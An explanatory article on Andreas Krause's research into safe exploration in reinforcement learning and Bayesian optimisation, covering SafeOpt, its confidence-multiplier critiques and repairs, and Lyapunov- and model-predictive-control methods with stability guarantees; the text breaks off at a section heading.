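# Andreas Krause on safe exploration and provably safe reinforcement learning

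## Krause's research problem: learning by trial when a trial can do harm

Safe exploration means learning by trying actions with unknown effects without breaking a stated safety limit. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour from the rewards and penalties that follow its actions. Andreas Krause, a professor of computer science at ETH Zurich, has worked on it with students and colleagues for more than a decade. Their two best-known results are SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm that looks for the best setting of a machine without testing an unsafe one, and a 2017 reinforcement learning method with a proof of stability. The proofs for both methods cover the learning period, when the system still knows little and is most likely to do damage.

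Krause came to safe exploration by studying which data are worth collecting. He completed his doctoral thesis on optimal information gathering at Carnegie Mellon University in 2008, taught at Caltech and joined ETH Zurich in 2011, according to ETH Board's *Mastermind of active machine learning* (2021). At ETH he leads the Learning & Adaptive Systems Group, which studies reliable decision making under uncertainty. He was also the founding chairman of the ETH AI Center. INSAIT's undated biography, *Prof. Andreas Krause*, still lists him as chairman, but it may be out of date, since it also lists a co-directorship at the Swiss Data Science Center that the center's own page, *Andreas Krause*, now marks as past. As of 2026, he represents the ETH AI Center as a voting member of the committee that steers the Swiss AI Initiative, a joint effort with the university EPFL, according to Swiss AI's *Organization*.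 He co-founded the ETH spin-off LatticeFlow, which assesses AI models for reliability and risk, and LatticeFlow AI lists him as its scientific advisor. His research now extends well beyond safe exploration. His March 2026 keynote, described in CPAL's *Keynote Speakers* (2026), was about test-time training, which adapts a large pre-trained model to the case at hand with a few extra training steps.

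### Why ordinary trial and error will not do

The flight controller of a small four-rotor drone contains a few numbers, called gains, that set how hard the motors respond when the drone is off course. The drone drifts if the gains are too low, and overcorrects, swings and crashes if they are too high. The best values depend on the weight of the battery, the wear on the motors and many other factors that data sheets don't record, so engineers have to test values in flight.

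Standard reinforcement learning is poorly suited to problems where a trial can do harm. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) point out that most of its algorithms explore all possible actions and guarantee a good policy (the rule by which the system chooses an action in each situation) only in the long run. The policies tried before then may wreck the machine. Their example is a self-driving car, which should improve with experience but cannot learn by steering at random, because that would almost certainly end in a crash.

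Tsinghua University's *Safe and Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the abstract of a lecture by Krause, says that exploration in games is mainly a matter of computing, while in the real world it is costly and may be dangerous. A simulated drone can be reset after a crash, but a real crash can wreck the drone, and a badly chosen dose can harm a patient. Krause (2018), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gives this danger as the reason most earlier work kept exploration inside simulators. Simulation only postpones the difficulty, because models built from physics tend to be accurate near normal operation and less accurate far from it, where accidents happen.

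AI safety researchers took up the same problem at about the same time. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed safe exploration among five practical research problems. They gave the example of a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. One remedy they discussed was to let a system explore freely inside a region where even a bad action is recoverable, as when a drone flies high enough for someone to take over in time. Berkenkamp and colleagues cite the paper, and their method in effect calculates such a region and enlarges it as data come in.

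### One setting at a time, or one step after another

Krause's work covers two versions of the problem, and they call for different mathematics.

In the first, the engineer picks one setting of the gains, flies a fixed manoeuvre, notes the result, lands and picks another. Every trial starts afresh, so a trial affects later ones only through what the engineer learns from it. Statisticians call this a bandit problem because it resembles that of a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", by playing them. Safety here means that some measured quantity must stay on the right side of a limit in every trial.

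In the second version, the system learns while it runs, and each action changes the state from which the next one starts. For the drone, the state would be its position, speed and tilt. This is reinforcement learning in the full sense, and it makes safety harder to define. A sharp turn can do no immediate harm but leave the drone too tilted and too close to the ground to recover. An algorithm must therefore check both that an action is harmless now and that the system can recover afterwards. The 2017 paper does this with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity. If it falls at every step, the system will settle at its goal.

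The bandit version has the considerable advantage of needing no model of how the machine moves. But Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the policy these methods produce suits only the task on which the engineer tuned it, and that the system has to return to its starting point after every trial, which a car in traffic cannot do.

### What one test flight can establish

Suppose the engineer varies a single gain on a scale from 0 to 10 and measures the lowest height the drone reaches during the manoeuvre. For safety, the drone must not drop below 30 cm. In the only flight so far, at setting 4, its lowest height was 80 cm. Is it safe to fly at setting 5?

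Measurements alone cannot show that an untested setting is safe. The height could be 80 cm at setting 4 and fall to zero at 4.01, and no measurement at 4 would rule that out. Testing more settings does not solve the problem, because a sudden drop could lie between any two of them. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore call safe learning of this kind "impossible without further assumptions", giving the example of a discontinuous system, in which a slight change of policy can produce drastically different behaviour. Evaluating a safety proof in this field therefore means asking which assumption it makes and how anyone would know whether that assumption is true.

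The simplest candidate is a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how fast a function can change as its input changes. If the engineer knows that the height cannot change by more than 20 cm per unit of gain, then the height at setting 5 is at least 60 cm, and every setting from 1.5 to 6.5 satisfies the height limit. This conclusion does not involve probability, but it depends on the 20 cm figure being correct. If the true figure is 40 cm, the drone could be on the floor at setting 6, which is within the range calculated to be safe.

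Krause's methods add a statistical model that learns from data, usually a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process gives a best estimate of an unknown function at every input, along with a standard deviation. It starts from a baseline and a rule, called the kernel, for how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. In the drone example, the baseline is 50 cm with a standard deviation of 30 cm at every setting, and the correlation between two settings a distance d apart is exp(−d²/8). The correlation is therefore 0.88 for settings one unit apart and 0.14 for settings four units apart. After the flight at setting 4 (treating the measurement as exact), the estimate close to 4 moves up towards 80 cm and the standard deviation there shrinks. Far from 4, both stay near their starting values.

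A confidence interval is the range in which the true value is assumed to lie. It extends some number of standard deviations, called the interval multiplier, on either side of the estimate. The table shows the worked example, rounded to whole centimetres.

| Setting | Estimate (cm) | Standard deviation (cm) | Lower end, multiplier 2 | Lower end, multiplier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 79 | 7 | 64 | 50 |
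| 5 | 76 | 14 | 48 | 20 |
| 6 | 68 | 24 | 20 | −27 |
| 8 | 54 | 30 | −5 | −65 |

A cautious algorithm certifies a setting only if the lower end of that setting's interval is above 30 cm. Setting 5 passes with a multiplier of 2 but fails with a multiplier of 4, in which case the engineer has to move outwards from setting 4 in smaller steps. Before the first flight, the interval at multiplier 2 ran from −10 to 110 cm for every setting, so none would have passed. (A negative height means that the model cannot rule out a crash.) These methods therefore need someone to supply a starting point already known to be safe.

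### Where the multiplier comes from

The guarantee now depends on the multiplier, which a theorem has to justify. One common approach uses the RKHS norm, which measures how complicated a function is relative to the chosen Gaussian process model. RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions one can build by adding bumps whose shape the kernel determines. The norm is small for a curve that stays near the baseline or departs from it gently, and large for one that swings up and down over short distances.

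In the drone example, a curve that is 80 cm at both setting 4 and setting 5 can have a norm of about 1, while one that drops from 80 cm at 4 to 20 cm at 5 must have a norm of at least 4.1. When measurements are exact, the error of the estimate never exceeds the norm times the standard deviation, so an upper limit on the norm can serve directly as the multiplier. With this kernel, that limit also caps the curve's steepness at 15 cm per unit of gain for every unit of norm. Noisy measurements require a more complicated formula, but a larger assumed norm still means wider intervals.

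Suppose the engineer assumes an upper bound of 2 on the norm, but the real drone follows the steeper curve. The interval at setting 5 runs from 48 to 105 cm, while the true height is 20 cm. The algorithm certifies the setting and the flight breaks the safety limit, which nobody could have predicted from the measurement at setting 4. The proofs assume that a valid upper bound on the norm is known. An engineer can't measure that bound directly, as they could the drone's weight, so the guarantees' value in practice depends heavily on whether the assumed bound is correct.

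The confidence bounds behind this line of work come from Srinivas, Krause, Kakade and Seeger (2010), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*. The International Conference on Machine Learning gave the paper its Test of Time award in 2020. In one version of their theorem the unknown function is a random draw from the Gaussian process, and the engineer chooses from a finite list of N settings. For the interval at trial t they take the multiplier to be the square root of β, where

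β = 2 ln(N t² π² / 6δ)

and δ is the accepted probability that any interval, at any setting in any trial, misses the truth. For a thousand settings and a δ of 5 percent, this gives a multiplier of about 4.6 at the first trial and 6.3 at the hundredth, a good deal more than the 2 of everyday statistics. A second version drops the random draw and assumes a limit on the RKHS norm instead. (Notation varies between papers: in the 2017 paper β is the multiplier itself, with no square root.)

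The 2010 algorithm, GP-UCB, uses these intervals to find good settings quickly. UCB stands for upper confidence bound, and the algorithm next tries the setting whose interval has the highest upper end. The upper end can be high because the estimated score is high or because the uncertainty is large, so the search does not get stuck on the first decent result. Krause and his co-authors proved that, for common kernels, the average shortfall from the best possible score tends to zero as trials accumulate.

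The rule does not take safety into account. Suppose the engineer wants the greatest possible height and runs GP-UCB on the drone with a multiplier of 2. The next flight would be at about setting 6.5 (or 1.5, which ties with it), where the interval runs from 10 to 117 cm. The rule uses only the upper end, 117 cm. In the 2010 theorem, a crash also counts as just one low score among many, and later successes dilute it. SafeOpt keeps the intervals and uses the lower end too.

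### What a high-probability guarantee promises

A high-probability guarantee is a proof that, if its assumptions hold, no violation occurs during the whole run, except with a small, chosen probability. Separate 95 percent intervals would not give this guarantee over a hundred flights, because about five of them would be expected to miss. If the misses were independent, the chance of having none would be 0.6 percent. Berkenkamp and colleagues instead require their intervals to hold for every state, every action and every number of measurements at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. This requirement is why the multipliers grow so large. The guarantee is also stronger than one that holds in expectation, which some earlier methods offered and which allows individual trials to break the limit as long as the average respects it.

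Krause usually pairs safety with completeness. He describes his methods as "guaranteed to be both safe and complete", where complete means that they converge to a "reachable optimum". Completeness rules out an algorithm that is perfectly safe but useless because it never flies the drone again. "Reachable" is a real restriction, because a method that moves only through certified settings may never get to the best gain if it lies beyond a stretch of settings that crash the drone.

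Both promises hold "under some regularity conditions", a phrase that recurs in the abstracts of Krause's talks and covers the assumptions about smoothness and complexity described above. The probability δ does not include the chance that those assumptions are false. A δ of 5 percent therefore means that the drone has at least a 95 percent chance of surviving if the engineer chose the right kernel and a large enough norm. Measurements can never confirm that these choices were good, because the function may be steeper between the measured points or beyond them. They can sometimes expose a bad choice, but this may happen too late. A reading of 80 cm at setting 4 followed by one of 20 cm at setting 5 would prove that a Lipschitz constant of 20 was too small, but the flight at setting 5 would already have broken the limit.

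## SafeOpt: finding the best setting without testing an unsafe one

SafeOpt searches a finite list of settings for the one with the highest score, but every setting it tests must score at least a fixed threshold, h. Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause (2015) introduced it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. They developed it partly for spinal cord therapy, where physicians choose among many patterns of electrical stimulation and a bad pattern can hurt the patient. In this first version, the score being maximised is also the quantity that must stay at or above the threshold.

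### One round of the algorithm

The user supplies at least one safe setting to start from, a kernel for the Gaussian process, a Lipschitz constant L and an upper limit on the RKHS norm. Each round has five steps.

1. The algorithm computes a confidence interval for every setting and keeps only the part that overlaps with the interval from the round before. Intervals can therefore shrink but never grow.
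2. It updates the safe set. A setting x′ enters if some setting x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where ℓ(x) is the lower end of the interval at x and d is the distance between the two settings.
3. It marks the "expanders", the safe settings that might enlarge the safe set. The test is the same, with the upper end of the interval in place of the lower end.
4. It marks the potential maximisers, the safe settings whose upper end is at least as high as the best lower end in the safe set.
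5. From these two groups it tests the setting with the widest interval.

In an example with whole-number settings from 0 to 10, the safety threshold h is 1 and the score can fall by at most L = 0.5 per unit. Setting 0 is the safe start, and measurements there put the lower end of the score's confidence interval at 2.0. The score is therefore at least 1.5 at setting 1 and at least 1 at setting 2, so both settings enter the safe set.

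Suppose a test at setting 2 gives an interval from 1.2 to 1.8. The lower end extends the safe range by only 0.4 units, to 2.4, which adds no new whole-number setting. Setting 2 also can't be the best, since setting 0 scores at least 2.0. But it is still an expander, because a true score of 1.8 would extend the safe range to 3.6, so the algorithm has a reason to test it again. If further measurements raise the lower end to 1.6, the safe range reaches 3.2 and setting 3 joins the set.

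A simpler method would apply the GP-UCB rule inside the safe set, always testing the setting with the highest upper end. Setting 2's upper end of 1.8 is below the lowest score setting 0 could have, so this method would never return to setting 2 or discover setting 3.

### What the theorem promises

Now suppose the true scores are 2.1 at setting 0, 2.2 at 1, 1.7 at 2, 1.5 at 3, 1.3 at 4 and 0.9 at 5, then climb to 3.0 at setting 10. Even with exact knowledge of the first five scores, SafeOpt could not certify any setting beyond 4.6 as safe. It will settle on setting 1 and never find the higher peak. It cannot skip setting 5, because any certificate that reached from the lower settings to setting 6 would also cover setting 5, which is closer and unsafe. (With two or more gains to vary, there may be a safe route around the unsafe settings.) The search would stop at setting 4 even if setting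 5 scored a safe 1.1, because the scores at the lower settings could not prove it safe in advance.

Sui and colleagues therefore judge the algorithm against the best score in the reachable set. It consists of the settings that the certification rule can add, step by step from the safe start, if measurements determine each score to within a chosen accuracy ε. No algorithm with the same assumptions and accuracy could certify more settings.

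Their Theorem 1 assumes that the safe start really is safe, that L and the norm limit are correct, and that the measurement noise is bounded and averages zero. It then makes two statements, which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

- every setting that SafeOpt tests scores at least h;
- after a finite number of tests, which the theorem specifies, the setting that SafeOpt recommends scores within ε of the best in the reachable set.

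If all the intervals contain the true values and L is correct, the certification rule cannot admit an unsafe setting, which proves the safety half. For the second half, repeated tests keep narrowing the widest interval among the expanders. Once that interval is narrower than ε, either the safe set grows or the algorithm has already certified everything reachable.

### Tests on simulated functions, film ratings and rat data

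Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, which ignores safety, and with the simpler method described above, which they call Safe-UCB. For the first comparison, designed to fit the theory, they drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process on a 50-by-50 grid. For each function, they ran 100 tests from each of 100 random safe starting points. SafeOpt came closer to the reachable optimum on average than Safe-UCB, which sometimes got stuck at a low-scoring edge of its safe set. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely sampled below the threshold, while GP-UCB did so many times.

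The second comparison used MovieLens-100k, a set of ratings that 943 people gave to 1,682 films. A recommendation counted as unsafe if the user had rated the film below the average of all ratings. For one user, SafeOpt started from *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had given top marks, and recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*. The user had rated all four above the average, but GP-UCB's fourth choice, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it. Over runs of 300 recommendations, SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe choices, but it did make some, which can happen because film tastes need not fit the assumed model.

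The third comparison used recordings of how the muscles of rats with spinal cord injuries responded to 351 stimulations in 126 electrode configurations. GP-UCB soon broke the safety limit, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable set. The authors had fitted the kernel to data from these same stimulations, which a physician would not have for a new patient.

SafeOpt alternates between enlarging the safe set and looking for the best setting inside it. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduced StageOpt, which expands the safe set first and optimises afterwards. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced an add-on that takes suggestions from any ordinary optimiser and investigates safety only where a suggestion requires it, which reduces testing in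 regions that don't matter.

### The multiplier in the proof and the multiplier in the code

The main criticism of SafeOpt is that the program people run is not the one covered by the theorem. The proof needs intervals that extend √β standard deviations either side of the estimate, where

β = 2B + 300 γ ln³(t/δ).

B is an upper bound on the squared RKHS norm, t is the trial number, and γ is the information gain, the most information that t measurements can give about the function under the Gaussian process model. With B = 1, γ = 5, t = 10 and δ = 0.05, β is about 223,000 and the multiplier is about 472.

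Intervals that wide are impractical. In the drone example, a setting with an estimate 50 cm above the height limit would count as safe only once the standard deviation had shrunk to about a millimetre. If each reading has a noise of 5 cm, that takes more than 2,000 flights at a single setting. The number of tests that the theorem gives as sufficient is even larger, at more than a trillion for five reachable settings, an accuracy of 0.1, a noise level of 1 and an information gain held at 5.

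Much of this excess came from loose mathematics. StageOpt uses a later formula that adds the norm limit to a much smaller noise term. For the same numbers, again with a noise level of 1, it gives a multiplier of 5.2. But the formula still includes the norm limit, which somebody has to supply.

In practice, programmers have mostly used a small constant as the multiplier. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found published versions that used 2, 3 and 4, and knew of no implementation that used a theoretically sound value. They infer that even the original SafeOpt experiments relied on a rule of thumb. The proof does not hold with a fixed multiplier like these, but the algorithm may still be safe, so they measured how often it was unsafe.

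Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on every function. They used the correct kernel and a valid Lipschitz constant, which left the multiplier as the likely source of any excess failures. With a multiplier of 2, SafeOpt broke the safety limit in just under 4 percent of runs on average, and in 2,862 of the 10,000 runs on the worst function. The table gives these results and those for two repairs they propose. Its last column shows the value of the final recommendation on a scale from the safety limit (0) to the true maximum (100).

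| Version | Runs that never got started (%) | Runs with a violation, average (%) | Runs with a violation, worst function (%) | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier 2 | 1.9 | 3.95 | 28.6 | 88.8 |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.86 | 13.4 | 88.8 |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, assumed norm 10 (correct) | 30.4 | 0 | 0 | 82.5 |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 68.3 | 0 | 0 | 76.7 |
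| LoSBO | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 90.9 |

### Two repairs and what they assume

Real-β-SafeOpt replaces the constant with a modern bound that the program calculates from the data as it runs, so the theorem applies again. Given the true norm, it never broke the safety limit, but in almost a third of the runs the intervals were too wide for the search to start. Doubling the assumed norm raised that share to two thirds. With an assumed norm of a quarter of the true value, it broke the limit in up to 13 percent of runs, while the theory allowed 1 percent. An engineer would therefore have to get the norm roughly right before the first test. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and know of no way to derive a numerical bound on it from realistic knowledge about a machine. They also reject the advice to choose a very cautious value, because nobody can tell what counts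 as cautious for a quantity with so little physical meaning.

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, removes the norm from the safety check. It certifies a setting x′ as safe if y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where y is the reading at x and E is the largest possible measurement error. In the earlier example, with an error of at most 0.2, a reading of 1.8 at setting 2 guarantees a true score of at least 1.6 and certifies settings up to 3.2. The Gaussian process still decides which safe setting to test next, but an error in it can only slow the search. The multiplier can therefore be tuned without affecting the safety guarantee, which holds with certainty instead of high probability.

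LoSBO's safety now depends on L, the limit on the slope, and E, the limit on sensor error. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can reason about these limits in a way that they cannot about a norm, and this seems right. In their experiments, however, they calculated L from the true function and added 10 percent, which an engineer could not do for an unknown machine. If L is too low, LoSBO can certify an unsafe setting, just as SafeOpt can. LoSBO also lacks half of Theorem 1, because there is no proof that it gets close to the best reachable setting, although it did so in the tests.

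Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, keep the norm but estimate it during the run, because they consider the assumption of a known limit "highly unrealistic". At each step, their algorithm generates many random functions that agree with the measurements so far, calculates their norms and uses a value near the highest as its estimate. They prove that the method is safe with high probability and test it on a real inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to balance upright. The proof needs a new assumption, that the norm of the real function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. This means the machine must be typical of the kind of function the programmer chose to generate. A machine with an unusually sharp drop between two measured points would violate this assumption. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization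 and its ramifications for control* (2025), the sequel to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), concludes that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms while that safety depends on a numerical limit on the norm.

### The case for small multipliers

Small multipliers have worked well on real machines, as Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used SafeOpt to tune two gains of a small commercial drone that had to shift its position by one metre. They used a multiplier of 2 and dropped the Lipschitz constant, counting a setting as safe if the lower end of its own confidence interval was above the threshold. The grid held 10,000 combinations of gains, some of them certain to crash the drone, and an ordinary optimiser would have tested an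 unstable one first. In 30 flights, SafeOpt found a smooth, fast controller and never tested a combination below the threshold, which they had set relative to the performance of the starting gains.

Intervals can be wide even with a small multiplier. The drone team chose a kernel under which changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could alter performance drastically, so uncertainty grew quickly away from each tested point. A cautious kernel can partly substitute for a larger multiplier, and an engineer may find it easier to judge. The functions in the simulations by Fiedler and colleagues may also be rougher than the performance functions of many real machines.

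The accelerator results are more mixed. In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (2022), Kirschner, Mutný, Krause and colleagues tuned a proton accelerator at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. They used a method related to SafeOpt that searches along one line at a time, with a multiplier of only 1. At full beam intensity, they adjusted 16 magnets while monitoring 224 signals, any of which could trigger an automatic shutdown. One variant completed the task twice without a shutdown. Another, which varied one magnet at a time, caused a shutdown and stopped after 110 steps. The researchers suspect that the confidence intervals were wrong or that a noisy signal was too close to its limit. They recommend adding a safety margin, which they had not used in this experiment. CMA-ES, a standard optimiser with no safety rule, caused a shutdown after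 50 steps.

In the largest experiment without an unsafe choice, Sui, Zhuang and their co-authors used StageOpt for 564 stimulation trials over ten weeks with a tetraplegic patient who was relearning to grip. After about 400 trials, the algorithm's stimulation patterns were clearly better than the physicians' best choice.

The drone experiment is limited evidence of safety because the theorem is about whole runs and the experiment reports only one. If 28 percent of runs broke the limit, as on the worst simulated function, a single run would have a 72 percent chance of showing no violation. Success on one machine also does not establish that the same multiplier suits another, and finding a suitable one by trial and error means making the trials that SafeOpt should prevent. The heuristics are easiest to defend where something else limits the damage, as the automatic shutdown did at the accelerator.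 A violation there meant lost time, so the method only had to make violations uncommon. With a patient or an unprotected machine, the user is relying on the first run to be safe, which is the case the proof was meant to cover.

### More than a few settings at once

SafeOpt is also hard to use on machines with many adjustable parameters, because it checks every combination of values on a grid. With a hundred values for each parameter, a controller with two gains has 10,000 combinations, and a machine with 16 magnets has 10³². Fiedler and colleagues put the practical limit at about three parameters. Their alternative, LoS-GP-UCB, uses the safety check from LoSBO but searches the safe region without a grid.

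The algorithm in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) also needs no grid, and no Lipschitz constant. It picks the test that should reveal most about whether other settings are safe. Its safety proof still requires a bound on the RKHS norm.

Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, address problems with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The team includes Yanan Sui, the first author of SafeOpt. In their simulated test with 1,000 dimensions, SafeOpt could not expand its safe set. Their algorithm compresses the problem into fewer dimensions and searches near the best safe point found so far. It also relaxes the guarantee, requiring each test to be safe with a chosen probability, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee covers the whole run. It can admit a setting when only the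 upper end of the interval clears the limit, while SafeOpt requires the lower end to clear it. According to their analysis, the looser rule is valid only if the required probability of safety is below one half, and the algorithm uses the lower end for stricter requirements.

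## Reinforcement learning with stability guarantees: the 2017 paper and its successors

SafeOpt starts afresh after every trial, but a system that learns while it runs may be unable to recover from its last action. For example, suppose a motor has to balance a rod upright but can exert at most half the torque needed to hold it horizontal. The motor can hold the rod still at any angle up to 30 degrees from vertical, but a rod at rest at 31 degrees will fall whatever the motor does.

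Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore define safety as staying in the region of attraction, the set of states from which a given policy always brings the system back to its goal state. For the rod, the goal is to stand upright and motionless. The region depends on the policy, since a poor controller may let the rod fall from a 10-degree tilt that a better one could correct. Learning is safe if no exploratory action takes the system out of the current policy's region and no change of policy shrinks that region. The definition does not cover obstacles, so a car that drove over the pavement on its way back to the middle of its lane would still count as stable.

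### Checking that the energy falls

The user supplies a rough model h, usually from physics, which predicts the next state from the current state x and the action a. A Gaussian process models the errors g of that prediction, so the real system is

f(x, a) = h(x, a) + g(x, a).

Together they give a predicted next state with a confidence interval around it.

The user also supplies a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like the height of a ball in a bowl. For mechanical systems, the total energy is often a good choice. Let V(c) be the set of states where v is at most c. If v falls at every step from every state in V(c) except the goal, the system can never leave V(c), because v would have to rise above c. It must also settle at the goal eventually. Checking a single step from each state in V(c) is therefore enough to establish the system's long-term behavior.

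The next state is uncertain, so the algorithm uses the highest value that v could take there. If the predicted next state is m, the confidence interval extends a distance r on either side, and v has the Lipschitz constant L_v, that value is at most

U(x, a) = v(m) + L_v r.

No computer can check infinitely many states, so the algorithm checks a grid in which every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. Each grid point has to vouch for the states around it, which requires a larger drop in v. Theorem 2 gives the size of this margin. Suppose that every grid point x in V(c) satisfies

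U(x, π(x)) < v(x) − Lτ,

where π(x) is the action that the policy chooses in state x. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, V(c) is a region of attraction for that policy. The constant L limits how quickly the one-step change in v can vary between neighbouring states. It equals L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v, where L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the system and the policy. A policy that reacts abruptly has a large L_π and needs a finer grid. The theorem assumes that these constants are correct and that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the confidence intervals contain the truth.

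For example, if a system has states between −1 and 1, its goal at 0 and v(x) = x², the Lipschitz constant of v is 2. At state 1, v is 1, so with a grid margin Lτ of 0.2, its highest possible next value must be below 0.8.

- If the predicted next state is 0.7 plus or minus 0.1, the highest value is at most 0.49 + 0.2 = 0.69, and the state passes.
- If the prediction is 0.7 plus or minus 0.4, the bound is 0.49 + 0.8 = 1.29, and the state fails.

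The best estimate is the same in both cases, and only more data can turn the failure into a pass.

Close to the goal, no action can pass the test, however much data is collected. At state 0.4, v is 0.16 and its next value would have to be below −0.04, but v is never negative. The method therefore needs an initial policy already known to be safe in a small region around the goal, and it counts that policy's actions there as having passed.

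### Learning without leaving the region

In each round, the algorithm adjusts the policy, finds the largest c for which every grid point in V(c) passes, and takes a new measurement. It may try any action in V(c) whose worst-case next state is still in V(c), even if v rises. With c = 1 in the example, an action at state 0.5 with a predicted next state of 0.6 plus or minus 0.1 gives an upper bound of 0.56 on the next value of v. This bound is more than the current value of 0.25 but well below 1, so the policy can bring the system back afterwards. From the set S of permitted state-action pairs, the algorithm picks the one with the widest confidence interval, where a measurement should reveal most. The current policy takes over whenever exploration reaches the edge of the region.

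Theorem 4 covers this learning process. It adds the assumption of a known upper limit B on the RKHS norm of the model error g, and sets the interval multiplier to

β = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where σ is the noise level and γ the information gain. Write R for the true region of attraction of the current policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following hold together in every round:

- V(c) ⊆ R, so the certified region never extends beyond the true one;
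- f(x, a) ∈ R for every pair (x, a) in S, so no measurement takes the system out of the region.

The theorem also guarantees that, after finitely many measurements, S contains every pair that an ideal learner could have certified from the same start if it could determine the next value of v to within a chosen accuracy ε. SafeOpt has a corresponding guarantee about the reachable set.

The claim of full exploration assumes that the system can reach whichever state the algorithm selects to measure next. But the fallback policy steers the system towards the goal, and Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that unreachable states limit any such scheme in practice. Krause's later co-authors Wendl, As and colleagues write in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) that the method relies on someone resetting the system by hand at every time step. This objection weakens the exploration claim more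 than the safety claim, because the two safety statements hold whichever permitted measurements the system takes.

### The pendulum experiment and the cost of the grid

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum that a weak motor had to keep upright. They gave the algorithm a rough model that understated the mass and ignored friction. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. For the Lyapunov function, they used the estimated future cost from each state, which falls as the system nears its goal. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true one. The controller performed far better than the initial policy, and the pendulum had never fallen.

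The program differed from the theory in two ways. Finding the policy with the largest certified region is computationally intractable, so the researchers improved the policy by gradient descent and then calculated its region, which gave up the exploration guarantee. They also fixed the multiplier at 2, so Theorem 4 does not cover the experiment, as with SafeOpt's fixed multipliers. With a norm limit of 1, a noise level of 1, an information gain of 5 and a δ of 5 percent, the theorem's formula gives about 13. The researchers say the smaller value gives a high-probability guarantee for each state separately, but not for all states jointly. A region of attraction needs the joint guarantee, because one wrongly certified state can be enough to let the system escape.

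The pendulum's state has two dimensions, angle and speed. A grid with 100 cells per dimension has 10,000 cells for two dimensions and a trillion for six. A computer that checked a million cells per second would take more than 11 days to certify one policy for a six-dimensional system. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using a fine grid only where the check requires it. They also point out that certification does not have to run in real time, because the machine can keep using its last certified policy for as long as necessary.

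A poorly chosen Lyapunov function can also exclude much of the safe region. If v is a simple quadratic, V(c) is always an ellipse or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and the largest ellipse that fits inside an irregular region may leave out most of it. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) used a neural network as v. Its output is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere whatever its weights, and they trained it to match the shape of the safe region of a simulated pendulum. This lets the learner explore more of the region, but the learner still has to check the drop in v on a grid.

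### Planning a way back at every step

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) removed the grid in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*. In model predictive control, a standard engineering technique, the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. Their version uses the Gaussian process to predict an ellipsoid of possible states at each step of the plan. It accepts a plan only if every ellipsoid stays within the system's limits and the last lies entirely inside a small safe region, where a backup controller can keep the system within those limits indefinitely. If the controller cannot find a new plan at the next step, it completes the old one and then switches to the backup.

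Their Theorem 8 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system never breaks its limits. Those limits can include the edges of a lane, which the 2017 definition of safety left out. The proof assumes the backup controller and its safe region, valid confidence intervals, and a system whose motion has no random component. It does not show that the controller ever learns to do its task well.

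In the main test, a simulated cart had to carry an upright pole along a rail and stop just short of the end. The researchers compared their method with a similar controller without a return plan, over 48 runs per setting. The table shows the share of runs that failed and the average final cost of the successful ones, where lower is better.

| Steps planned ahead for the task | Failures, no return plan (%) | Cost, no return plan | Failures, with return plan (%) | Cost, with return plan |
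|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5 | 282 | 0 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 164 | 0 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7 | 153 | 0 | 163 |

A 15-step return plan eliminated the failures and raised the cost by only 7 percent. With shorter plans, the cart was safe but did its task badly. These results support the idea of always keeping a way back, but the set-up was favourable. The multiplier was again 2, and the researchers designed the backup controller from the simulated cart's true equations, which an engineer would not have for an unknown machine.

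### From no violations to a limit on expected cost

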